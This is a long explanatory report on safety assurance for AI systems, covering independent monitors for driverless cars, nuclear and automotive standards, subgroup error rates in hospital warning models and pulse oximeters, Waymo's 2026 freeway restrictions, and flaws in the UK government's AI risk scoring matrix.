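The monitor must be able to prevent the hazard. SMIRK has a "safety cage" that rejects images unlike the training data and applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground. The cage can prevent ghost braking, but it can't make the car brake for someone the detector has missed. It may also increase misses. If it wrongly rejects 2% of the pedestrians that the detector finds, the overall miss rate rises from 7% to about 9%.

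The car needs a second system that can apply the brakes independently if the AI misses a pedestrian. This could be a conventional radar brake that stops for any solid object ahead. Its task is simpler than the AI's, which can be an advantage. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that only checked for obstacles would not have needed to classify her.

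However, such a brake acts late and hard, and it may stop the car for an empty cardboard box that the AI has correctly recognised. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest copying nuclear plants, where a limitation system acts before an emergency shutdown is needed. In a car, a second AI system could change lanes early to avoid the box. The emergency brake would then seldom have to act, though the safety claim would still depend on it.

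### What independence is worth

The value of a monitor depends on how often it works when the AI has failed:

chance that both miss = chance that the AI misses × chance that the monitor misses when the AI has missed

Suppose the AI in a driverless car misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and all its misses happen in low sun. Low sun affects 1% of encounters, and the AI misses one pedestrian in ten in those conditions. The company is considering three monitors.

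| Monitor | Chance that it misses when the AI has missed | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| A radar brake that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in any light | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A second camera system with the same weakness in low sun | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A program that checks the AI's actions against the AI's own list of objects | 1 in 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The radar brake and the second camera system have the same overall miss rate, one in 1,000, but the car with the radar brake is 100 times safer than the car with the second camera. Most of the benefit of a second camera system is lost because it and the AI are more likely to fail in the same encounters. This would be true even if the system came from another supplier, shared no software with the AI, and made errors in low sun that were unrelated to the AI's. The program that checks the AI's list adds no protection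 against missed pedestrians, because they are not on the list.

If a safety case multiplies the failure probabilities of two systems to claim a one-in-a-million chance of joint failure, confirming that figure would take about 3 million encounters without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of multiplication "naive" because it assumes the systems fail independently. They see no feasible way to validate independence and no strong reason to expect it, since some situations are hard for any system to interpret.

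Safety engineers already have methods for this problem. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes common mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, from common cause failures, in which one event, such as a flood, disables several systems. A team can list the conditions that might defeat both the AI and its monitor, then test the two together in those conditions. With the second camera system, 300 encounters in low sun without a joint miss would support an overall claim of one in 10,000, which would otherwise take 30,000 encounters chosen at random. The team would also have to show that low sun is the only condition in which both systems fail.

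### Adelard's advice for nuclear sites

Adelard wants nuclear operators to analyse the whole system, which it calls an "AI-modulated system", before the AI component. The whole system includes the operators, sensors, connected software and training data. It comes first because nobody can list every way a neural network might fail, so the safety case has to show what the rest of the system will do when the network fails.

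An operator can make one of three claims about a hazard:

- **The failure is tolerable.** A robot inside a fenced area may move unpredictably if it cannot hurt anyone or damage anything important there.
- **Something else prevents the harm.** A conventional limit on a valve may stop the AI from opening it too far.
- **The AI removes more risk than it adds.** A robot may make mistakes that a person would not, but it keeps people away from radiation.

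The last claim is the easiest to abuse because an enthusiastic buyer can overestimate the benefit. Adelard also requires the remaining risk to be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

Monitors can watch the AI's inputs, internal state or outputs. Adelard is doubtful about relying on inputs and internal state. A program that looks for unfamiliar images learns what is familiar from the training data, so it can inherit gaps in that data. A model's "confidence" score is not the probability that it is right, and engineers should not use it in reliability calculations. Limits on outputs are easier to justify, although strict limits remove some of the benefit of using AI.

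Adelard considers human supervision most realistic when a person approves all the AI's decisions, or at least the important ones. However, a plausible error may give that person no sign that anything is wrong. Adelard also expects operators to be able to do the task themselves with conventional tools. This could be expensive, since companies often buy AI so that they can employ fewer or less skilled people.

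A system that keeps learning in service is even harder to assess, because the operator would have to show that every change the system might make to itself is safe. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases and would limit continuous learning to uses where any future behaviour is tolerable. The operator can instead freeze the model, as the MAA recommends for aircraft, and approve each retrained version before using it. A frozen model's accuracy may still fall slowly as sensors wear and operating conditions change, so the operator has to keep checking that the model's input data resemble the data used to train and test it.

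### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for road vehicles

Carmakers already had two relevant standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, which includes much of the risk from machine learning. For example, a working camera and detector may miss a pedestrian in dark clothing.

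ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance specific to AI. According to Adelard, it addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. It also describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a developer can use to argue that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The document covers a vehicle's interactions with external AI, such as a traffic system that recommends speeds, but not the development of that AI. A carmaker that relies on the recommendations therefore needs separate evidence about them, or has to make sure the car stays safe when they are wrong.

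### How far existing standards can stretch

One advantage of adapting existing standards is that engineers and regulators already know how to use them. Another is that an AI component usually sits inside a machine that has to meet them anyway. In ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), consultants found the regulator's safety assessment principles strong, although the supporting guidance needed interpretation for AI. McDermid and colleagues describe AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 as extensions of established safety engineering, which has already adapted to composite aircraft parts and to software that helps doctors make decisions. Two of the group, Jia and Habli, helped to write AMLAS and so are not neutral, but all three also concede that the methods are "proving hard to adapt at sufficient pace".

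Applying a familiar standard can still lead to the conclusion that a particular use of AI cannot yet be justified. Adelard concludes that AI components cannot currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software, and expects AI to be ruled out for some highly critical functions. It recommends that the industry develop its methods on systems that inform, advise or have limited control before attempting full autonomy. Bloomfield and Rushby reached a similar view of AI perception in 2024, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Bloomfield also co-wrote Adelard's 2021 review. Their argument from the limits of testing is still sound, and better scores on a test set would not answer it.

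These positions conflict less than they seem to. An operator can use the existing standards to decide how much of a safety function may depend on AI, and can exclude AI entirely from a reactor's emergency shutdown. The shutdown system can measure temperature and pressure with conventional sensors, and it has a safe state to move to. Excluding AI is much harder for a driverless car in city traffic, because no conventional sensor can tell that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road, and stopping suddenly can itself cause a crash. Its developer therefore cannot rest the whole safety claim on a simple monitor. One option is to give the vehicle a simpler task. A shuttle bus on its own track, for example, does not need AI to recognise pedestrians and other traffic.

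## Using evidence from one in the other

Some of the evidence in an AI assurance report can be reused in a safety case. An organisation that has already paid for the report will want to do this, because testing is expensive and both exercises examine the same system.

| Type of evidence | What an AI assurance report can supply | What a safety case usually still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Performance tests | Error rates, overall and by group | A limit derived from the hazard, and what happens after each kind of error |
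| Data quality | Sources, gaps, labelling checks, who is represented | Rare but dangerous cases, and what the live system does when data stop arriving |
| Robustness | Results on noisy, altered or unfamiliar inputs | Tests of the particular disturbances that the hazard analysis identified |
| Cyber security | Penetration tests, access controls, certificates | Which attacks could injure someone, and a safe state to move to |
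| Human oversight | Who can override the system, training records, tests of explanations | How often people catch an error in time |
| Change control | Version history and approvals | The effect of each change on the hazards, and repeat tests |
| Monitoring | Accuracy over time, complaints | Near misses, and a trigger for withdrawing the system |

Most of the gaps arise because an assurance provider can test a model without knowing the consequences of the model's mistakes. For example, a robustness test of a ward warning model might add random noise to patients' heart rates. But if the main danger identified in the hazard analysis is missing observations, the safety team needs a test that removes readings.

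A problem in one row of the table can also cause a problem in another. In techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, the consultancy Synoptix gives the example of a security breach that introduces bias. If an attacker altered one group's records before the ward model was retrained, the retrained model could miss more deteriorations in that group.

An AI assurance provider can use safety evidence too. The hazard log lists the errors that could hurt people, which helps an auditor decide what to test. A drill that measures how many errors supervisors catch is better evidence of human oversight than a policy that gives supervisors the right to intervene.

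### Five questions before reusing a result

A team can ask five questions to decide whether a result belongs in a safety case. These questions are a working rule, not part of any standard. In a fictional example, a hospital is considering a supplier's assurance report that gives the supplier's ward warning model a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it raised an alert before 95% of deteriorations.

| Question | What the hospital finds | What it should do |
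|---|---|---|
| Is it the same claim? | The supplier counted every alert, even one five minutes before a cardiac arrest | Count only alerts that left staff enough time to act |
| Is it the same system version? | The supplier tested version 2.1, but the hospital is installing 2.3, which has a higher alert threshold | Repeat the test on 2.3 at the new threshold |
| Are the operating conditions the same? | The test used complete records from teaching hospitals | Run the model on the hospital's own wards without showing staff the alerts |
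| Does the pass mark come from the hazard? | The supplier chose a benchmark of 90% | Calculate a limit from the harm the hospital will tolerate |
| Is the evidence independent enough? | The supplier ran the test, and a consultant reviewed a summary | Have someone else check the raw results |

Even a small change between versions of a model can matter. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares two versions of an emergency department model, one with race as an extra input. Both had an overall accuracy of 76.75%, but adding race reduced sensitivity for Black patients from 53.5% to 43.2%. Among 1,000 Black patients whom the hospital went on to admit, the version with race would miss about 103 more.

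Validation in this field often does not match operating conditions. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* notes that developers had used only past records to validate most warning scores in use. Those records can list a blood result under the time a nurse took the sample, although on a live ward the model would not receive it until hours later.

The more harm a system could cause, the more independent the evidence for it should be. A supplier's own figures may be enough for choosing which product to try, but a hospital shouldn't rely on them alone when patients could die, as Epic's original sepsis model showed.

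A result that fails one of the questions can still support a smaller claim. For example, the test of version 2.1 is some evidence that the approach can work, and the hospital can use it to help plan its own test.

### Counting the missed patients

Suppose the hospital tests version 2.3 on its own wards, counts only timely alerts, and again finds a sensitivity of 95%. If 1,000 patients deteriorate in a year, the model misses 50. Nurses and the simpler NEWS2 score catch 80% of those, leaving 10 whom nobody notices in time.

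The hospital has decided to tolerate no more than one unnoticed deterioration in 100. The model's miss rate can therefore be at most:

0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 0.05

A sensitivity of 95% is just enough, but the hospital then finds a sensitivity of only 80% in a subgroup of patients who account for 100 of the deteriorations.

| Patients | Deteriorations | Model's sensitivity | Missed by the model | Missed by everyone |
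|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 100 | 80% | 20 | 4 (4%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 96.7% | 30 | 6 (0.7%) |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 10 (1%) |

The subgroup has 10% of the deteriorations but 40% of the missed cases. Its rate of unnoticed deterioration is four times the limit, although the hospital as a whole meets the limit. As with the press camera's hand detector, the problem doesn't show in the overall figure, so the hospital should apply the limit to each group it can identify.

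With only 100 cases, the true sensitivity in the subgroup could plausibly be between about 71% and 87%. Even 87% is too low, so the hospital doesn't need to wait for more data before acting.

It makes sense to start with the groups at highest risk. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model for predicting deaths among intensive care patients. Of the age groups tested, patients aged 80 or over had the highest death rate, at 17.1%, and the model was worst at distinguishing which of them would die.

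### When a fairness finding is also a safety finding

An unequal error rate is a safety finding if the errors can injure people and the other barriers don't reduce the risk to a tolerable level. The subgroup's 80% sensitivity meets both conditions. If the hospital also used the model's alerts to decide which families get an early call from a support worker, the same gap would unfairly deprive some families of that service, but it would not injure anyone.

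Removing the unfairness does not necessarily make the system safer. If the supplier changed the model so that its sensitivity was 80% for everyone, the gap would disappear, but the model would miss 200 patients instead of 50.

A model can also pass a bias audit despite a dangerous gap. The model's sensitivity in the subgroup is 83% of its sensitivity in everyone else, which would satisfy the American four-fifths rule if an auditor applied it to sensitivity. Yet the model misses 20% of deteriorations in the subgroup, six times the 3.3% it misses in everyone else. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a similar problem among 112,077 patients who had colorectal cancer surgery. Models for predicting readmission passed the four-fifths test for Black patients compared with white patients, although error rates differed significantly between racial groups.

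Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate the oxygen level in blood, are a well-documented medical example. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* reports on five devices that NHS England's scheme supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. At the same true oxygen level, all five gave higher readings for people with darker skin. This barely affected the standard measure of overall accuracy, but the devices missed low oxygen much more often in these patients. The devices also gave fewer false alarms for these patients, so an auditor who checked only false alarms might have concluded that they favoured people with darker skin.

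*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites figures from the New England Journal of Medicine. When a pulse oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. Such errors can cause physical harm. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* cites evidence linking them to more organ dysfunction and deaths, less use of supplemental oxygen and delays in treating COVID-19.

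The problem can also cause a backup to fail. NEWS2 gives 3 points for an oxygen level of 91% but only 1 point for 94%. If an oximeter reads three percentage points too high, a patient who should score 7, the threshold for an emergency response, scores 5. A warning model that uses the same reading may miss the patient too. If the backup catches only 60% of the model's misses in the subgroup, the number of unnoticed deteriorations rises from four to eight.

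If the oximeter is the source of the error, retraining the model cannot fully correct it. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, examine whether single-wavelength light sources could reduce the bias. They modelled the risk from published error figures, so a hospital would still need tests on patients.

Small samples can also make fairness results misleading. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The model detected 83% of events among white patients and 57% among Black patients. The researchers reported it as fair because the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.07). But the plausible range for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, too wide to support a claim of equal performance. For a safety case, the hospital would need evidence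 that the detection rate was above the required minimum in each group, which a non-significant difference does not provide.

A model can also do well on a fairness test and still have a safety problem. In their test of Epic's second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues found no major disparities attributable to age, sex, race or ethnicity alone. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number staff would receive, but a large share of the remaining alerts were false.

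### One assurance case for several properties

A team can keep shared evidence in one place by writing an assurance case that covers safety and other properties. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes assurance cases in *Annexe 5* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act.

The ICO's version starts with goals, such as fairness or safety. Under each goal, the team makes claims about properties the system must have, argues for those claims and attaches evidence. The team should also state the context and assumptions, so that a reader can see where a claim stops applying.

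One of the ICO's examples would need more work before it could go into a safety case. The claim is that a system is "sufficiently robust", and the argument is that developers trained it on deliberately difficult examples. The evidence would show that they did this training. A safety assessor would also want to know how often the trained system still fails in such difficult conditions, and whether those failures are rare enough.

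Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, have developed a similar approach called ethical assurance. It applies the methods of safety cases to goals such as fairness and explainability, using evidence from project design, model development and deployment. The institute also offers an open-source tool, the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, for building and sharing these cases. An assurance case makes it easier to challenge a broad promise such as "our model is fair", because critics can see which claim lacks evidence. The method does not set a limit on acceptable unfairness or give anyone the power to refuse the system.

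For the hospital, the case might look like this:

**Top claim:** Version 2.3 of the warning model is acceptable for use on this hospital's adult wards.

- **Safety:** The risk from missed, late and false alerts is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.
  - No more than one deterioration in 100 goes unnoticed in any patient group. *Evidence: subgroup tests and tests of NEWS2 as a backup.*
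  - Staff respond to alerts in time. *Evidence: drills and response times on the wards.*
- **Fairness:** No group receives a worse service without a good reason. *Evidence: the same subgroup tests, and a review of the causes of any gap.*
- **Privacy:** The hospital may lawfully use these records for this purpose. *Evidence: a data protection impact assessment and access logs.*
- **Explanation:** Nurses can see why an alert has appeared. *Evidence: tests with nurses.*

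The top claim is true only if all four claims below it are true, so the hospital cannot offset a safety failure with excellent privacy. The subgroup tests support two of the claims, but each claim has its own acceptance criterion. If the supplier changes the model, the hospital can trace which claims relied on the old results.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) also proposes considering privacy and equity alongside safety. A larger document may make the safety argument harder to find, which was already a problem with many military safety cases. A reviewer should be able to read the safety part on its own. The ICO suggests keeping confidential evidence in a repository that only certain reviewers can open, which would let the hospital publish a readable summary.

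### Waymo's crash record and the freeway closures

In 2026 the American driverless taxi company Waymo had to stop driverless operations on California's freeways despite a very good crash record. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in about 182 injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

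An independent study found much the same for an earlier period. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving and found 81% fewer injury crashes. It also found 68% fewer crashes overall that were serious enough to report to the police, but this reduction varied widely between cities.

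The freeway problem began in April, when Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo explained that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. All the affected cars had new software by 29 June.

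The new software did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. It also cited a car that appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

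Suppose Waymo wanted to use the 82% figure in a safety case to show that its cars stay out of closed freeway lanes. The figure would fail four of the five questions:

- **Claim:** It measures injury crashes, so a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone does not count against it.
- **Version:** It combines many software releases. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions.
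- **Conditions:** The comparison covers surface streets, because Waymo had too few freeway miles.
- **Threshold:** The benchmark is the average human driver, not a limit on how often a car may endanger road workers.

The figure has more independent support. Waymo publishes its data, researchers have peer-reviewed the method, and the IIHS result is similar. Waymo claims that its cars are safe enough in a separate safety case before releasing a new configuration. It uses the crash record to check performance afterwards, and doesn't present the figure as proof of that claim.

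There is a good argument for giving the crash record a lot of weight. It measures injuries to real people, and at Waymo's rates, replacing a million of its city miles with human driving would add about three injury crashes. Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV left the city service running, so its decision is compatible with accepting that the cars are safer than human drivers there.

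The DMV also had good reason to act. The same kind of error had recurred after a fix, and it exposed people on foot to fast cars. Eleven entries without an injury are weak evidence of safety. If the entries were independent, even a 24% chance of injury per entry would produce no injuries in 11 entries about 5% of the time. A low average crash rate would not make that risk to road workers acceptable.

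It is harder to say whether the bar reduces injuries overall, because some passengers will travel on the freeway with human drivers instead, and Waymo has not published a comparison of freeway crash rates. The DMV could still reasonably require Waymo to control a known hazard before resuming.

To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its corrective action works. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance follows good industry practice, but a safety case would also need to show how quickly remote staff can get a car out of a closure. If the limit were one wrong entry in 10,000 closures, Waymo would need about 30,000 representative encounters without a wrong entry to be 95% confident of meeting it. Simulations and staged closures could supply most of these encounters if they included the gaps between cones that the cars drove through in May.

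## Recording safety among an organisation's other AI risks

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and most managers who fund an AI system will never open it. They are more likely to look at a risk register, which lists things that could go wrong. A patient's death may be one row among dozens in that list, and a badly designed register can put it near the bottom.

### The UK government's toolkit

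The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has been available since 8 September 2026 to public-sector teams that design, buy or run AI. It contains guidance, questions for identifying risks and a workbook for recording them, though a team can use its existing risk register instead. The toolkit applies the risk process in *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government document that covers every kind of risk departments face.

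The toolkit has nine categories of risk: financial; legal and regulatory compliance; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; contestability and redress; technical robustness; security; and people and the environment. Several match the five principles in the UK's 2023 white paper. Safety belongs in the last category, which covers physical and mental well-being, critical infrastructure and the environment. Privacy has no category of its own, so data protection comes under legal compliance.

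To find safety risks, a team asks whether the system could affect anyone's well-being, how to protect vulnerable users, whether poor data could cause a safety problem, and what might happen in unexpected situations. The team also asks whether any legal or regulatory safety requirements apply. This is the closest the guidance comes to directing teams to a formal regime, but it doesn't name one. The laws that teams must consider "at a minimum" include human rights, equality and data protection law, but not health and safety or medical device law. A team that has never heard of the NHS clinical safety standards could therefore answer "no" to the question about safety requirements in good faith.

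The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact, by financial loss | Impact, by delay to a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% | Below £10,000 | Below 1 hour |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 | 1–4 hours |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 | 4–8 hours |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million | 8–24 hours |
| 5 | Above 80% | Above £1 million | Above 24 hours |

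The full impact table also covers staff turnover, complaints and reputation, but has no entry for injury or death. It classes a 25-hour delay as "catastrophic", but a team must decide for itself how to score a death. Health services have had a better table for years. The Business Services Organisation's *Model matrix* (2026), from Northern Ireland's health service, has a row for physical and psychological harm to patients, staff or the public. A hospital should add such a row before it scores any risks.

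The team multiplies likelihood by impact to get a risk score between 1 and 25, then compares it with the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take. The UK government describes five levels of appetite (averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager) and expects departments to adapt the descriptions. They should certainly adapt the ones for people and the environment, because "averse" should be the strictest level but is worded more loosely than "minimal". An "averse" organisation rejects projects with a high chance of harming people, whereas a "minimal" one accepts only those with a low chance.

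Finally, the team chooses a treatment. It can avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. Transfer works well for financial risks but badly for risks of injury. For example, one suggested treatment for poor accuracy is to tell users that they rely on the system's outputs at their own risk. That might move some of the liability from the hospital to a nurse, but the patient would be in just as much danger.

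### A register for the ward model

Suppose the fictional hospital from the previous section fills in a register for version 2.3 of its warning model. In one subgroup of patients, four of the 100 deteriorations each year go unnoticed, against a limit of one.

| Category | Risk | Likelihood × impact | Treatment | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and environment (safety) | A patient in the subgroup deteriorates and nobody notices in time | 1 × 5 = 5 | Limit: more frequent observations | Clinical Safety Officer |
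| Fairness | The model misses more deteriorations in the subgroup than in other patients | 5 × 3 = 15 | Limit: retraining by the supplier | Equality lead |
| Legal compliance (privacy) | Staff look up risk scores without a clinical reason | 2 × 3 = 6 | Limit: access controls and logs | Information governance lead |
| Security | A cyber attack stops the model for more than a day | 2 × 5 = 10 | Limit: keep NEWS2 running separately | Head of IT security |
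| Financial | The supplier raises its annual price by £60,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | Transfer: a fixed-price contract | Finance manager |

Each score is defensible on its own, but the ranking is absurd. The risk that a patient dies unnoticed ranks last, below the risk of a price rise and below the fairness risk, which comes from the same gap in the model's performance.

### What a multiplied score can hide

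The safety row scores low because someone read "four in 100" as 4% and gave it a likelihood of 1. That 4% is the chance for a single deterioration. The toolkit's guidance sets no time period for likelihood, so the hospital could equally have scored the chance over a month or a year.

| Question | Probability | Likelihood | Score at impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this deterioration go unnoticed? | 4% | 1 | 5 |
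| Will at least one go unnoticed this month? | About 29% | 3 | 15 |
| Will at least one go unnoticed this year? | About 98% | 5 | 25 |

The danger to patients is the same in all three rows. Other government guidance avoids this problem by specifying a time period. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials estimate the chance of a non-malicious event, such as a flood, over five years, and of a malicious one, such as a cyber attack, over two. The Orange Book also mentions frequency "over a given time period", but the toolkit leaves this out.

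Even with a set period, very different risks can get the same score. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and an almost certain but trivial loss (5 × 1) both score 5. Under the toolkit's own financial bands, these could be a 4% chance of losing £5 million, which has an expected cost of £200,000, and a 90% chance of losing £2,000, which has an expected cost of £1,800.

The matrix can even rank risks in the wrong order. A 25% chance of losing £60,000 has an expected cost of only £15,000 but scores 3 × 3 = 9, so it outranks the £200,000 risk. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, summarises a conclusion from Cox's mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which is that a matrix can lead to worse-than-random decisions where frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Many safety risks follow that pattern.

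The lowest likelihood band is the biggest problem for safety. The toolkit gives every likelihood below 5% a score of 1. A pressure vessel with a 4% chance of a fatal burst each year would therefore get the same score as one that met the limit of 1 in 100,000 in the earlier example, even though its risk is 4,000 times higher. Adding a shutdown function that cut the chance from 4% to 1 in 100,000 would not change the score in the register, so the function could look like a waste of money.

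The guidance does not warn about any of this. It acknowledges that scoring can be complex and recommends estimating likelihood from past data, tests of the model, expert judgement and trials. But better estimates would not help much if the scale put them all in one band.

Finer bands help a little. In the National Risk Register, three of the five bands are below 5%, divided at 0.2% and 1%. The United Lincolnshire Hospitals NHS Trust's *Risk Scoring Guide* (2018) separates 0.1–1% from 1–10%. But the National Risk Register's lowest band would still include both a 0.19% chance and a 1 in 100,000 chance, although the first is 190 times the second.

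Another option is to replace multiplication with a table in which experts have chosen each rating. A clinical safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* uses one with ratings from 1 to 5. It also gives a very unlikely catastrophe the same rating as a near-certain minor harm (3), but it gives an unlikely harm of middling severity a lower rating (2). The toolkit ranks the catastrophe below the middling harm, because 1 × 5 is less than 2 × 3. The NHS ranking is more sensible for a hospital, where a death matters much more than several moderate injuries.

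### The case for simple matrices

Many organisations use matrices despite these faults, with some reason. Talbot lists the same mathematical flaws but finds matrices very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data. A team with 40 risks and a two-hour meeting cannot calculate a failure probability for each, but it can agree that a likely loss of £1 million deserves more time than an unlikely loss of £5,000. People can also discover disagreements by comparing scores. If a nurse scores a missed alert at 5 and the supplier scores it at 2, they need to discuss why their scores differ.

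Risk matrices are popular, but Cox noted that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, which found that matrices were not always better than a short piece of text. People understood matrices better when the labels reflected how fast the values rose, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The first experiment asked members of the public about imaginary floods, so professional risk managers might do better, but many of the managers who read an AI register will not be risk specialists.

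A risk matrix is good enough for deciding which risks to discuss first, and for risks where a mistake would be easy to correct, but it cannot show that a safety risk is tolerable.

### Pointing to the safety assessment

The hospital already has a much better measure of its safety risk than a score of 5, because its safety assessment compares the number of unnoticed deteriorations with a limit. A sensible working rule is that the register should point to the safety assessment, name its owner and give its status, without scoring the result again or averaging it with anything else. The safety row would then become:

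| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A patient in the subgroup deteriorates and nobody notices in time |
| Assessed in | Safety case report for version 2.3, hazard 7 |
| Result | Four in 100 unnoticed; the limit is one |
| Status | Not accepted; the model must not go live |
| Owner of the assessment | Clinical Safety Officer |
| Who can accept the risk | Medical director |
| Reopen if | The model, threshold, staffing or backup changes |

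The UK government already lets a team that has completed the relevant parts of its cyber assessment use them to answer many of the toolkit's security questions. There is no such provision for a safety case, but the guidance does not prevent a team from using one the same way. The privacy row could likewise refer to a data protection impact assessment or to the ICO's *AI and data protection risk toolkit*, which is about reducing risks to individuals' rights and freedoms.

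Averaging can understate serious harm in two places. The first is within a single risk, where the toolkit lets a team use a weighted average of several outcomes as the impact score. Suppose an unnoticed deterioration could cause a death (5), a drop in morale (3), a small compensation payment (2) and a few complaints (2). With equal weights, the impact is 3. The toolkit also lets a team use the highest score, here 5, and the hospital should always do so for safety. The UK government is firmer in the Orange Book, telling organisations to rate the most severe credible outcome.

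A manager might also average the scores across the register. The five scores in the hospital's first register average 9. If the hospital negotiated a fixed price and the financial score fell from 9 to 3, the average would fall to 7.8, and a dashboard would show improvement even though no patient was safer. Any dashboard should therefore show the safety status separately, in words.

The safety team also needs to know what is added to the register. An attacker who changes patients' observations could cause missed alerts, and a finance manager who cancels NEWS2 training to save money would leave staff less able to use the backup. The Clinical Safety Officer should see every new row, whatever its category, and decide whether it belongs in the hazard log too.

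If a system needs no formal safety assessment, the safety row should refer to the record of that decision, and the team can score any minor safety risks in the usual way.

### Who can accept a safety risk

In the toolkit, senior leaders set the risk appetite, ideally with the departmental board's approval, and a team can accept any risk within it. That works for a budget overrun, but the formal regime determines who can accept a safety risk. In defence, it is the accountable person. Under the NHS standards, the hospital accepts its own remaining risk, so it needs to name an executive who can do this. NHS trusts already write procedures for this. For example, the Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) has a section on which clinical risks are acceptable.

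The supplier should not accept the hospital's risk, and neither should the project manager, who may be under pressure to launch on time. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) suggests that audit committees ask whether accountability for safe AI use is clear, including for AI inside other companies' products. This is useful for a hospital whose electronic record system might gain a prediction feature in a routine update. The guide also warns that pilots can gradually turn into live use without proper controls. On a ward, this could happen within days if nurses in a silent trial found out how to see the alerts.

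The next matter is when to escalate a risk to someone more senior. Score thresholds can vary by subject, as they do in the Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *Risk rating Score Guide Matrix* (2023), where the type of risk affects which register it goes to. Events make better triggers for safety, because nobody can lower them by changing a 3 to a 2. The hospital might use these:

- Any patient group exceeds the limit for unnoticed deteriorations: the Clinical Safety Officer tells the medical director the same day.
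- A patient comes to serious harm after a missing or late alert: the medical director decides whether to suspend the model.
- The Clinical Safety Officer and the medical director disagree about whether a risk is acceptable: the chief executive hears both before the model goes live.

Such triggers follow the Orange Book's advice that boards should have agreed ways of hearing about significant problems quickly.

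No level of risk appetite can authorise a breach of safety law. In the toolkit's example wording, an "eager" organisation takes on projects with a high risk to people's well-being if the benefits could be exceptional. But a board sets its appetite to pursue its own objectives, and the workers, patients and members of the public to whom it owes safety duties have not agreed to waive them. Under the UK government's Orange Book, decisions about treating risks must take account of all an organisation's obligations, not only economics.

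For the same reason, a gain elsewhere cannot cancel a safety duty. Suppose the ward model saves the hospital £500,000 a year, and an alarm for overdue observations would cost £10,000 and prevent some deaths. Under the ALARP test, the hospital compares the cost of the alarm with the risk it would remove. A good privacy score doesn't affect that comparison, and neither does the £500,000, except as a sign that the hospital can afford the alarm.

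A safety benefit, however, belongs in the safety case alongside the risks. If the model prevents deaths in one way and contributes to them in another, the person accepting the risk should see both effects. Better care for most patients would still not excuse the result in the subgroup.

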